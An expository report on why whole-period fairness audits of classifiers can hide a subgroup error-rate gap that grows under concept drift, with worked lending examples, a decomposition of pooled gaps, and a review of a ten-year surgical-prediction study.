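# Whole-Period Audits and Windowed Monitoring of Subgroup Error Rates Under Concept Drift

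## Error rates, audits, windows and drift

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as borrowers likely to default or repay, or patients who will or will not return to hospital. Organisations that use one may audit it for fairness, commonly by comparing how often it errs for different groups of people. The result is usually one error rate per group for a whole year or test set. But the economy, medical practice and the people described by the data keep changing, so a classifier that erred equally often for two groups at launch may later err more often for one of them.

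When can a classifier pass an audit that averages over a whole period even though its error rate for one group has risen throughout? Can statistical tools for detecting changes in data streams catch the rise in time, given that groups are often small, true outcomes arrive late and many records omit group membership?

### Error rates and the gap between groups

Suppose a lender runs a classifier over 1,000 loans that it has already made to members of group A. The classifier flags borrowers likely to default, so that staff can call them early and offer easier terms. A year later the lender knows the outcomes:

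| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Repaid | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Default is the "positive" outcome here, meaning the outcome the classifier is meant to detect. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier misses, 20 of 100, or 20%. The true positive rate, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the remaining 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier wrongly flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring product, also defines the false negative rate as false negatives divided by all positives. Each of these rates is calculated within one row of the table. The share of flags that are wrong is calculated within a column, and it is more than half, because 90 of the 170 flagged borrowers repaid,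 even though the false positive rate is only 10%.

Either outcome can be labelled positive, and switching the label swaps false positives and false negatives. In the lending example in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) treat repayment as the positive outcome, so a false negative is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender turns away.

The data also include 200 loans to members of group B. Of the 40 borrowers who defaulted, the classifier missed 12, so the false negative rate for B is 30%. Of the 160 who repaid, it flagged 24, so the false positive rate is 15%. The subgroup gap is B's rate minus A's, which is 10 percentage points for false negatives and 5 for false positives. Its sign shows which group has the higher error rate.

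Hardt and colleagues called the condition that both gaps are zero "equalized odds". Their weaker condition, "equal opportunity", requires only equal true positive rates. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that an auditor who checks only equal opportunity will miss any imbalance in false positives, so the condition is a bad fit for cases such as predicting which employees to fire, where a false positive means a good worker loses the job.

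The open-source toolkit Fairlearn measures how far a classifier is from equalized odds with the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the between-group spreads in true positive rate and false positive rate. For the lender, the difference is 10 points. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example with true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4, so the difference is 0.3. The classifier in that example marks members of the second group as positive 40% of the time whatever their true outcome, so its predictions carry no information about their outcomes, but the 0.3 doesn't show this. The measure also has no sign, so it would not change if a 5-point gap against one group became a 5-point gap against the other. Signed gaps are therefore better for tracking a system over time.

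The criterion of Hardt and colleagues depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and true outcome. They assume that this distribution is known and set sampling error aside, which is reasonable in a paper that proposes a definition. An auditor of a running system cannot assume that the distribution is the same in October as it was in March, or that one month of defaults is enough to estimate it.

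### Averaging over groups, averaging over time

"Aggregate" can mean two things, the first of which is averaging over groups. An auditor who does this puts all 1,200 borrowers into one table and finds a false negative rate of 32 in 140, about 23%. That is close to group A's rate of 20% because A accounts for 100 of the 140 defaults. Splitting the table by group prevents A's defaults from dominating the result.

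Error rates reported by group are still averaged over time. If an annual report lists 20% for group A and 30% for group B, the 30% could come from a steady rate or from one that rose every month. The pooled rate, which is computed from all cases in the period at once, gives more weight to months with more positives, so it can differ from the plain average of the monthly rates. Suppose the classifier misses 5 of a group's 10 defaults in one month and 9 of 90 in the next. The monthly rates are 50% and 10%, which average to 30%, but the pooled rate is 14 out of 100, or 14%.

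The alternative is to compute the rate separately in windows, which are stretches of consecutive cases or dates. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent cases, from a landmark window, which keeps everything since a fixed moment. A pooled annual rate is computed over a landmark window that opens on 1 January, and it is read only once, on 31 December. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) compares a "reference window" of data in which the model behaved as expected with a "current window" of the latest cases. It makes this comparison separately for each subgroup, and for any measure that can be written as a fraction, such as the false positive rate.

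### Static audits and what passing means

A static audit gives one verdict, from either a one-time test or a retrospective pooled report. In a one-time test, the auditor measures the gap between groups' error rates on a single data set, before launch or soon after. In a pooled report, the auditor computes each group's error rate at the end of a period from all the data in it. The one-time test misses a growing gap because its data predate the change. The pooled report misses it because the months when the gap was large are averaged with months when it was small.

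In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built models that predict complications after surgery in US veterans' hospitals. They tested the models once on held-back cases from 2013, then recomputed every measure in quarterly windows from 2014 to 2023. They conclude that one-time assessments during development cannot assure fairness. Merging the same ten years of records into one table would have produced a pooled report instead.

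A system passes the audit if its gap is within the tolerance, the largest gap that the audit accepts. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) recommends monitoring subgroup measures against a threshold that the organisation sets beforehand. This threshold has no natural value. The small software library documented in HexDocs' *Fairness Metrics Specifications* passes a model if the groups' shares of positive predictions differ by no more than 0.1, a default that the user can change. Other tolerances are ratios. Hardt and colleagues describe a formal version of the "80% rule" from the legal literature, under which one group's rate of favourable decisions must be more than 80% of the other's. Differences and ratios can give very different impressions when rates are low. For example, false negative rates of 2% and 4% are only 2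 percentage points apart, but one is double the other.

Even with an agreed tolerance, sampling error can make it unclear whether a model passes. In the 2013 test data of Davis and colleagues, the mortality model's sensitivity was 8.6 points higher for women than for men, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. The estimate is within a tolerance of 10 points, but the interval includes gaps of more than 20 points in either direction. An auditor who demands proof of a violation would pass this model, but one who demands proof of compliance would not. The interval is wide because the test set included so few deaths among women. The hospitals recorded more than 170,000 operations in 2013, but the test set was a fifth of the year's data, women accounted for 7.6% of operations, and about 1% of patients died, so it probably held fewer than thirty deaths among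 women. Splitting such data into quarters makes the problem worse, which is the strongest reason to pool.

### Concept drift, covariate shift and fairness drift

X is the information the classifier receives about a case, and Y is the true outcome. P(X) is the mix of cases, and P(Y given X) is the probability of the outcome for a case with that information.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays the same. This happens if, for example, a lender starts advertising to the self-employed and lends to more of them, but a self-employed borrower with a given income and debts is as likely to default as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X). For example, a recession can make a borrower more likely to default than someone with the same job, income and debts was last year. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) simulated such a recession, and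 employment variables gained predictive weight.

The literature uses drift terms inconsistently. Gama and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. They call a change in P(Y given X) "real" concept drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift, and they list several conflicting uses of "virtual". *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates seven names for a change in P(Y given X) alone, one of which, "population drift", has a different meaning in the survey by Gama and colleagues. The distinction between the two kinds of change is stable, though, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) still starts from it.

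Covariate shift, like concept drift, can change error rates. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of salaried defaulters and 40% of self-employed ones. If a fifth of a group's defaulters are self-employed, the group's false negative rate is 16%. If that share grows to half, the rate rises to 25%, even though the classifier's miss rate for each kind of borrower is unchanged.

Nor does every change in P(Y given X) move them. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) works out what happens when only the base rate changes within a group, so that more people default but the defaulters look like earlier defaulters and the repayers like earlier repayers. By Bayes' rule P(Y given X) generally changes in that case. The false negative and false positive rates do not, since each describes how the classifier behaves within one row of the table. What moves is the share of people it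 flags:

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × base rate

For group A, the share flagged is 10% plus 70% of the base rate, or 17% of borrowers when a tenth default and 24% when a fifth do. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) derives the opposite case, in which the mix of cases stays the same but P(Y given X) changes because deploying the classifier alters the decisions that people make. The share flagged then stays constant while the error rates generally change. The lender's phone calls could have this effect if they keep some flagged borrowers from defaulting. So an organisation that lacks outcomes and tracks only the share of people it flags in each group can see that share change while the error rates stay the same, or miss a change in the error rates because the share is constant.

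Fairness drift is a change over time in a subgroup gap, whatever the cause. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines it slightly more narrowly, as performance drift that differs across subpopulations. Davis and colleagues say that both uneven change in the data and updates to the model can cause fairness drift. A gap can also narrow because errors have grown in the better-served group, which most people would not consider an improvement.

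Drift also differs in its timing. In sudden drift, one relation replaces another at once, as when a government ends a payment holiday and borrowers who had been safe start to default that month. In gradual drift, the old relation gives way over time. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* distinguishes gradual drift, in which an old and a new process coexist for a while, from incremental drift, in which the parameters of a single process change step by step. In both cases, an auditor who looks at monthly rates sees a gradual change. In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns, for instance each winter when seasonal work stops. A yearly average cannot show a gap that opens every winter and closes every spring, and someone who compares December with July may mistake the seasonal change for a lasting decline. A single odd month is noise and, as Gama and colleagues note, requires no adaptation.

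Finally, drift can affect only one group. *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift* (Salazar, Gama and colleagues, 2024) defines group-specific concept drift as a change in P(Y given X, group) for one group while it stays constant for the others. Fairness can then fall while the overall loss stays fairly stable, especially if the affected group is small. The paper's lending example, a rise in applications from communities that banks had underserved, does not quite fit this definition because it is primarily a change in who applies. A clearer example would be the closure of a factory that employed mostly members of group B, if the classifier has no record of the employer. The same income and years in work would then mean a higher risk of default for B than before, while the risk for A would be unchanged. Giobergia and de Alfaro illustrate the effect on accuracy with census data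 in which women under 36 in private employment, about 10% of the population, start to earn more. The classifier's accuracy drops clearly for these women but only marginally overall. For example, a 20-point fall in accuracy on a tenth of the cases lowers overall accuracy by 2 points.

### Where the monitoring tradition comes from

Monitoring a running process for change began in factories. Walter Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* appeared in 1931, and E. S. Page published the cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, in 1954. Shewhart's chart compares only the newest observation or batch with a limit, whereas Page's method accumulates evidence and so detects small lasting changes much better, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. No such scheme is free of false alarms. *Signed Sequential Rank Shiryaev-Roberts Schemes* (2019)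 notes that a CUSUM is certain to raise one eventually even if nothing ever changes, so designers fix the average time until that happens.

Xie and colleagues also distinguish this real-time work from offline change detection, in which analysts search a finished record for when a change occurred. A retrospective pooled report is also offline, but analysts compute one rate for the whole record without searching for a change.

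Machine learning took up the problem in the 1980s, and the work grew quickly in the 2000s as data began to arrive in continuous streams. Gama and colleagues describe several detectors from that decade, including one from 2007 that compares accuracy over the whole stream with accuracy over a recent window and signals drift when recent accuracy is significantly worse. This is nearly a comparison of a pooled rate with a windowed one, but it tracks accuracy for everyone together. In 2024, Giobergia and de Alfaro still described drift detection in parts of the data as underexplored. Salazar and colleagues found that earlier studies of fairness under drift had mostly looked at drift that affects both groups at once.

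## How a whole-period average can hide a diverging subgroup

Suppose a larger lender than the one in the last section has 900 borrowers from group A and 100 from group B default every month. The classifier should have flagged all of them. It misses 10% of A's defaulters each month throughout the year. It misses 6% of B's each month until June, and then a growing share. The auditor's tolerance is 5 percentage points.

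| Month | A's false negative rate | B's false negative rate | Gap that month (B minus A) | Both groups together | Pooled gap since January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June, each | 10% | 6% | −4 | 9.6% | −4.0 |
| July | 10% | 8% | −2 | 9.8% | −3.7 |
| August | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10.0% | −3.3 |
| September | 10% | 14% | +4 | 10.4% | −2.4 |
| October | 10% | 18% | +8 | 10.8% | −1.4 |
| November | 10% | 22% | +12 | 11.2% | −0.2 |
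| December | 10% | 26% | +16 | 11.6% | +1.2 |
| Whole year | 10% | 11.2% | | 10.1% | +1.2 |

Over the year the classifier misses 134 of B's 1,200 defaulters, which is 11.2%. The pooled gap is 1.2 points, so the classifier passes comfortably. In December the gap is 16 points, more than three times the tolerance, and it has been over the tolerance since October. Someone who watches only the rate for both groups together sees it drift from 9.6% to 11.6%. (These are exact rates. Real monthly figures would scatter around them, a good deal for B.)

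The last column shows what an auditor would find by updating the pooled figure every month. At the end of November, B's pooled error rate is still slightly lower than A's, even though the classifier missed 22% of B's defaulters that month. If the lender continued the same count into the next year and B's monthly rate stayed at 26%, the pooled gap would not pass 5 points until May, seven months after the monthly gap did.

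Running averages are generally slow to change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model a series of decisions as tosses of coins whose bias may change, and distinguish the average over all tosses so far from "current fairness", the bias of the latest coin. They show that the toss at time t can move the average by at most 1/t. By December, B already has 1,100 cases, so 100 new ones could move its pooled rate by at most 8.3 percentage points (100/1,200), even if the classifier missed every one.

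The pooled gap also doesn't depend on the order of the months. If B's rate had started at 26% and fallen to 6%, the annual figures would be identical, so an auditor who has only those figures can't tell whether the system is getting worse or better. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both halved over the same period, from roughly 18% to 9%. A single figure for the six years would have hidden both declines. Even with both declines visible, the audit could not establish from aggregated data whether the agency had become fairer or just more competitive for everyone.

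*KAISEN* (2026), a study of how fairness audits of clinical risk models fail, lists three situations in which an audit finds no disparity: there is none to find, the auditor examined features unrelated to the disparity, or the group was too small for a gap to show up. The lender's case is a fourth situation, in which the auditor tests the right groups with plenty of data but the disparity appeared late in the year.

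### Splitting the pooled gap into a gap term and a timing term

Let e_At and e_Bt be the two groups' error rates in window t, and let w_At and w_Bt be the share of each group's cases that falls in that window. For false negatives the cases are the group's actual positives, and for false positives its actual negatives. Each group's shares add up to 1, and its pooled rate is a weighted average:

E_A = Σ w_At e_At and E_B = Σ w_Bt e_Bt

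Now subtract E_A from E_B, and both add and subtract Σ w_Bt e_At, which is the rate A would have had if its cases had been timed like B's. Regrouping gives

E_B − E_A = Σ w_Bt (e_Bt − e_At) + Σ (w_Bt − w_At) e_At

The sum to the left of the plus sign, the gap term, is the average of the gaps in the separate windows, weighted by the number of B's cases in each. The other sum, the timing term, is zero if both groups' cases are spread over the year in the same way or if A's error rate never changes.

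Demographers have used this split for decades, with age groups in place of the lender's months. Evelyn Kitagawa proposed it in 1955 to divide the difference between two populations' crude rates into a difference in age-specific rates and a remainder due to age structure, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015). A country can have more deaths per head than its neighbour because people of each age die more often, or because more of its people are old. Economists apply the same algebra to wage gaps under the name Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder, and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives it in the form above.

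Splitting the pooled gap into a gap term and a timing term is partly arbitrary. An auditor could weight the window gaps by A's timing instead of B's, and *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. For example, suppose A errs at 15% in both halves of a year, and B errs at 25% in the first half and 5% in the second. If 80% of B's cases and 20% of A's fall in the first half, the pooled rates are 21% for B and 15% for A, a gap of 6 points. With B's timing, the gap term is +6 points and the timing term is zero. With A's timing, the gap term is −6 and the timing term is +12, so the two auditors would disagree about which group the classifier had served worse. This can only happen when the gap changes sign between windows, because if all the gaps have the same sign, their weighted average has that sign too.

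### Dilution, late onset, cancellation and timing

A large group dilutes a change in a smaller one only when the two are combined into a single rate. Group B accounts for a tenth of the lender's positives, so the 20-point rise in its rate raises the combined rate by only 2 points. Reporting the groups separately removes this dilution, so the decomposition contains only shares within each group, not group sizes. Separate reporting does not remove the other effects.

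The lender's defaults are spread evenly, so every month has a weight of one twelfth and the timing term is zero. The gaps from September to December add up to 40 points and contribute 40/12, or 3.3 points, to the pooled gap. If B's rate had matched A's exactly through August, the pooled gap would have been 3.3 points and the classifier would have passed, so late onset alone is enough to hide a 16-point gap.

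Cancellation lowers the average further. From January to August the gaps add up to −26 points, which takes 2.2 off the 3.3 and leaves 1.2 after rounding. If the auditor averaged absolute monthly gaps, nothing would cancel, and the result would be 5.5 points, which would fail the audit. But absolute gaps hide the direction of the difference. The gap was 4 points in both June and September, but in opposite directions, so an auditor comparing absolute gaps would report no change even though B's miss rate rose from 6% to 14%. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) compares absolute gaps but also reports the change in each group's own rate, which would reveal a case like this one.

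Cancellation is a known problem in online optimisation, where an algorithm makes a decision every round and must respect constraints over the long run. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) points out that one common measure adds up the constraint values over all rounds, so an algorithm can break the constraint in many rounds and offset this by satisfying it with a wide margin in others. A stricter measure adds up only the violations. If the lender's monthly gap must not exceed 5 points, the first measure takes the sum of the 12 monthly gaps and subtracts the 60 points allowed, which gives 14 − 60 = −46 and counts as no violation. The stricter measure gives 3 + 7 + 11 = 21, from October, November and December.

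Suppose B's 1,200 defaults had come at 150 a month through June and 50 a month afterwards, perhaps because the lender was withdrawing from the areas where B's members live. With the same monthly error rates, the classifier would have missed 103 of them, or 8.6%. The pooled gap would be −1.4 points, making B appear to be the better-served group. If B's defaults had instead grown from 50 a month to 150, its pooled rate would be 13.8%, still within tolerance. A's rate is constant in this example, so the timing term is zero in both cases, and B's timing matters only because it sets the weights in the gap term. A late rise in a group's error rate is therefore easiest to miss when the group is shrinking.

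### How large a gap can pass

Suppose the period has T windows with equal shares of each group's cases, and the gap never changes sign. Write g_t for the size of the gap in window t. The pooled gap is then the sum of all the g_t divided by T. No single g_t can be larger than the sum, so

largest window gap ≤ T × pooled gap ≤ T × tolerance

For 12 months and a tolerance of 5 points, the bound on a single month's gap is 60 points. The bound is tight, because eleven months of parity and one month with a 60-point gap average to exactly 5 points.

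A single very bad month is not the most likely pattern, but the same arithmetic applies to others. If an audit over T windows passes, at most T × tolerance / c of them can have a gap of c points or more. With 12 monthly windows and a 5-point tolerance, a 20-point gap can last three months, so nine months of parity followed by a quarter at 20 points would pass. A gap that opens in October and grows by equal steps can reach 30 points by December. One that widens in a straight line from zero in January can reach only 10, about double the pooled gap. The size of the gap a pooled audit can hide therefore depends mostly on how late the gap opens.

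The bound also grows with the length of the period. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Fairness Shields* that regulators usually assess fairness at intervals such as a year or a quarter. With a 5-point tolerance, the largest possible gap in a single month is 60 points when cases are pooled over a year and 15 when they are pooled over a quarter. Pooling over more than 20 months raises the bound above 100 points, where it excludes nothing. The bound is looser for windows with fewer cases. If both groups' cases are spread over time in the same way, a window with a share w of the cases can have a gap of up to the tolerance divided by w. For a month with 4% of the year's cases, a 5-point tolerance gives a bound of 125 points, which excludes nothing.

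Once the gap can change sign, the pooled gap gives no bound of this kind. If A errs at 20% all year while B errs at 40% for six months and at 0% for the next six, the pooled gap is zero even though A and B differ by 20 points every month. The only remaining limit is that error rates lie between 0 and 100%. In the lender's example, the monthly gaps through August sum to 26 points in B's favor, so the gap could have averaged 21.5 points over the last four months before the classifier failed the audit.

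### A pooled gap that no window shows

Pooling can also produce a gap where there was none. Suppose that in the first half of the year both groups have a false negative rate of 5%, and that in the second half a recession makes defaults harder to predict and both have 15%. The lender expanded during the summer into areas where mostly B's members live, so 80% of A's cases fall in the first half but only 20% of B's. The pooled rates are

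A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%

The classifier fails the audit with a 6-point gap, although its error rates for the two groups were equal in each half. The gap term is therefore zero, and the timing term, (0.2 − 0.8) × 5 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 15, accounts for all 6 points. Even if B's rates had been 4% and 13%, lower than A's in each half, B's pooled rate would still be 11.2%, against A's 7%.

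This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups, though strict usage reserves the name for a reversal. The standard example splits the data by department rather than by date. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) uses it to warn about group fairness measures. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but most of the departments shown admitted women at a higher rate than men. Men and women tended to apply to different departments.

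Pooling results over time is a known problem in online experiments, which often start a new design on a small share of users and then increase that share. Lathia (2017) relays a case where the new version had a much larger share of users on the last two days, so those days weighed more heavily in its average and made it look worse than the old one. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulated the problem with two million visitors to a fantasy football site. Frequent visitors tended to arrive early in the week and preferred the new page, while infrequent visitors preferred the current one. The experimenter correctly kept the current page when a tenth of visitors got the new one all week, but when the share was raised to half midway through, the pooled conversion rates wrongly favoured the new page.

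Using the same weights for both groups solves this problem. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that Simpson's paradox is then mathematically impossible. In an audit, this means calculating the gap in each window and then averaging the gaps with one set of weights. In the recession example the result is zero, which is correct. But common weights don't correct for late onset or cancellation. The lender in the opening table had the same timing for both groups throughout, and its pooled gap was still 1.2 points.

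Cano and colleagues treat this problem formally in *Fairness Shields*. A shield is a program that overrides some of a classifier's decisions to keep the gap between groups under a limit. They show that a shield can keep every period within the limit while the combined periods exceed it. In the worst case, two periods of T decisions each, with no gap in either, have a gap of 1 − 2/T when combined. This happens, for example, when the first period has one applicant from group a and the rest from b, all rejected, and the second has one applicant from b and the rest from a, all accepted. With 50 decisions per period, the groups' overall acceptance rates differ by 96 percentage points.

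They prove that if every period's gap is within the limit, the pooled gap must be too, provided the two groups have equal numbers of relevant cases in every period. The decomposition shows that a weaker condition is enough: each period must contain the same share of each group's total cases, as when one group has 900 cases every month and the other has 100. The timing term is then zero, and the pooled gap is an average of the period gaps, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Outside the worst case, the failure seems to be uncommon. In their simulations on four standard data sets, with ten periods of 50 decisions, no run had equal numbers from both groups in every period, yet the pooled gap stayed within the limit in 96% of runs for acceptance rates and in all runs for equal opportunity. I don't think this should reassure a lender much, because the paper assumes a fixed distribution of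 applicants, and the danger comes from changes such as an expansion that shifts when one group applies.

A limit on each group's own error rate, unlike a limit on the gap, holds for the whole period if it holds in every window. Cano and colleagues show that if both groups' rates stay between 5% and 15% in every window, their pooled rates do too, so the pooled gap cannot exceed 10 points. But a pooled rate within that range doesn't guarantee that the rate in every window was. In the opening table, B's pooled rate is 11.2%, though its monthly rate was above 15% from October on.

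### The case for cumulative measures

Some researchers who work on data streams think a fairness measure should cover the whole history. Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, counted all decisions up to the present, reasoning that a group rejected more often than the other could claim discrimination up to that time. The earlier *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (2019) instead measured the gap in acceptance rates in each new chunk of data and, if the gap was over a threshold, corrected the chunk before the classifier learned from it.

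*Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2019 paper, takes the cumulative view instead. It argues that disparities which look negligible at any one time can add up to serious discrimination. Its example is the wage gap between college-educated black and white workers in the United States, which started small and widened over the years. Its cumulative version of equal opportunity is the difference in true positive rates over all cases since the stream began. Apart from a small correction for the earliest cases, this is the signed pooled gap in the last column of the opening table.

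The FABBOO classifier tracks the cumulative gap in acceptance rates and moves its decision threshold for the protected group when the gap exceeds a limit. Across nine data sets, the average cumulative gap was 0.0066 for FABBOO and 0.0518 for a variant that measured the gap only within chunks of 1,000 cases. This is weaker support than it looks, because the comparison uses the quantity that FABBOO controls and the variant doesn't, and because six of the data sets had no time order, so the experimenters shuffled them at random. The variant also adjusted its threshold late and, on most of the data sets, classified less accurately. The comparison does establish that an organisation can't count on chunk-by-chunk correction to keep the cumulative gap near zero.

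The argument also has a difficulty, because a pooled gap is an average and doesn't accumulate. If B's false negative rate is 3 points above A's every month for ten years, the pooled gap is still 3 points, and neither the whole-period audit nor windowed monitoring will catch it with a 5-point tolerance. By the decomposition, if every window's gap is within tolerance, the pooled gap can exceed it only through the timing term, as in the recession example. The number of people affected does accumulate. With 100 defaults a month in B, a steady 3-point gap means 36 additional missed borrowers a year and 360 in a decade. An auditor who cares about that total should report it or set a tighter tolerance.

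Neither a monthly nor a cumulative error rate measures how much wage gaps widen because one decision affects the next. Measuring that would require following the same people over time.

Iosifidis and colleagues decide how far to correct a classifier by calculating how many more members of the protected group it would have had to accept to restore parity. The equivalent number for the lender at the end of December is 14, because the classifier missed 134 of B's defaulters and would have missed 120 at A's rate. This is a sensible measure of how B as a group fared over the year, and the right place to start if the lender owes the group compensation. But it is a net figure, because the classifier missed 26 fewer of B's defaulters than it would have at A's rate before September, and 40 more from September to December. These are different people, and a borrower who defaulted in December without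 a call from the lender gains nothing from someone else's call in March. The relevant figure for that borrower, and for anyone deciding whether to keep the system running in January, is 26%.

The offsetting matters more when the favored and disfavored groups switch. *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) repeats the argument for cumulative measures but observes that a group once discriminated against may later be the preferred one. When that happens, a signed cumulative gap cancels. FABBOO uses history for some purposes, but it sets its new threshold from a sliding window of recent cases. According to the FABBOO paper, using the whole history would slow adaptation and eventually hurt fairness. In its tests with simulated drift, shorter windows gave smaller cumulative gaps.

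Cumulative measures have a practical advantage. In the coin model of Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, a monitor can calculate the exact average outcome so far by storing a single running value, no matter how the coins change, but an estimate of the current coin's bias depends on assumptions about how fast the bias changes.

Most later work combines long-run and short-term assessment. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness often depends on the history of a process but also needs assessing at points along the way. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) designs shields with guarantees for both the short term and the limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) gives old disparities less weight over time, partly because perfect memory makes learning a fair policy intractable over long periods. If each month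 counts half as much as the one after it, the lender's discounted gap is 4.6 points in October, 8.3 in November and 12.2 in December. The classifier would then fail one month later than on the monthly figures. The choice of discount rate is partly a judgement about how long a past disparity should count against a system, which the data can't settle.

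## Evidence that subgroup gaps move after deployment

The fullest long-term record of real subgroup gaps is the surgical study by Davis and colleagues, which follows three models through ten years of operations in the US veterans' health system. Most of the other evidence comes from much smaller data sets or from systems for which nobody recorded the true outcomes.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

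The data cover 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients from January 2013 to September 2023. Davis and colleagues used 70% of the 2013 operations to train three random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one each for death within 30 days of surgery, unplanned readmission, and pneumonia. The inputs follow a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and leave out race. Each model flags patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, such as 3.7% for pneumonia. The researchers ran the models on past records, so the study measures how a frozen model's performance changes over time without doctors acting on its flags.

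In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Over the next ten years its accuracy fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and the gap grew (p < 0.01 for the trend). If the quarterly figures started near the 2013 result, the gap must have closed and then reopened in favor of White patients, so an auditor tracking its absolute size would have seen it shrink before it grew.

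Specificity, the share of actual negatives that the model correctly leaves unflagged, followed the same pattern. This is hardly a separate finding. Only 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia in 2013, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the other 97.7%:

accuracy = 0.977 × specificity + 0.023 × sensitivity = 0.977 × 0.810 + 0.023 × 0.722 = 0.808

The false positive rate therefore rose, meaning that the model wrongly flagged a growing share of patients who stayed free of pneumonia. It rose faster among Black patients. The study doesn't establish why, and it doesn't separate covariate shift from concept drift.

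The article reports trends by race and sex in accuracy, specificity and calibration. Trends in missed cases would be much harder to detect. An average quarter had about 7,300 operations on Black patients, and about 170 of these would have led to pneumonia at the overall rate. At the 2013 error rates, the standard error of a quarterly estimate is about half a point for specificity and 3.4 points for sensitivity. So even one of the largest data sets in this literature gives much less precise estimates for false negatives, which mattered most to the lender's borrowers, than for false alarms.

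Of the three models, the readmission model declined most in overall performance, but its racial gaps in accuracy and calibration were broadly stable. A fall in overall performance is therefore poor evidence that a gap has widened.

The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The models had started out more accurate for women, by 9.0 points for pneumonia, 9.6 for readmission and 12.5 for death, so accuracy for men fell further below accuracy for women. Although the pneumonia model was more accurate for women, it missed a larger share of their cases. In the 2013 test data, its sensitivity was 17.9 points lower for women than for men (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 34.4 points lower). Women had fewer complications, and a single threshold for everyone flags fewer people in a lower-risk group, which means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

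Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of outcomes. The calibration gap between the sexes narrowed in the original mortality and pneumonia models. In the pneumonia model, it narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Over the same ten years, that model became less fair by another measure.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, though they used a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05. Their table of starting gaps has 54 entries, covering nine measures, three models and two group comparisons. If they tested all 54 for a trend and no gap was really changing, the expected number of false positives would be about 0.5. They report ten trends below the threshold in the original models. Several involve measures that nearly duplicate each other, such as accuracy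 and specificity, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

### What model updates did to the gaps

The researchers also ran a second version of each model, which they updated when its calibration deteriorated. They tracked how predicted risks related to actual outcomes with a calibration curve that adapted as cases accumulated. A drift detector called ADWIN monitored the calibration errors and, if they grew, raised an alarm and returned a window of recent cases. A testing procedure then used those cases to choose between keeping the model as it was, shifting all its predictions up or down, stretching or compressing them as well, and fitting a more flexible curve. Every step used the whole population, which was 91% male. Over the ten years, this procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

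These corrections leave the trees unchanged and convert old predicted risks into new ones with the same formula for every patient, so if the threshold is fixed, the simpler corrections have the same effect as moving it. For example, a correction that halves everyone's odds of pneumonia turns a predicted risk of 7.1% into 3.7%. With a threshold of 3.7%, the corrected model flags the same patients as the old model would with a threshold of 7.1%. Both groups get fewer false alarms and more missed cases, but the size of these changes depends on the distribution of each group's predictions, which is not used in the correction. The readmission results are consistent with this explanation. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so a model trained on 2013 data would tend to overstate the risk. The updates restored the model's accuracy but reduced its sensitivity to below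 the starting level.

The effects on the gaps varied:

| Gap | Original model | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
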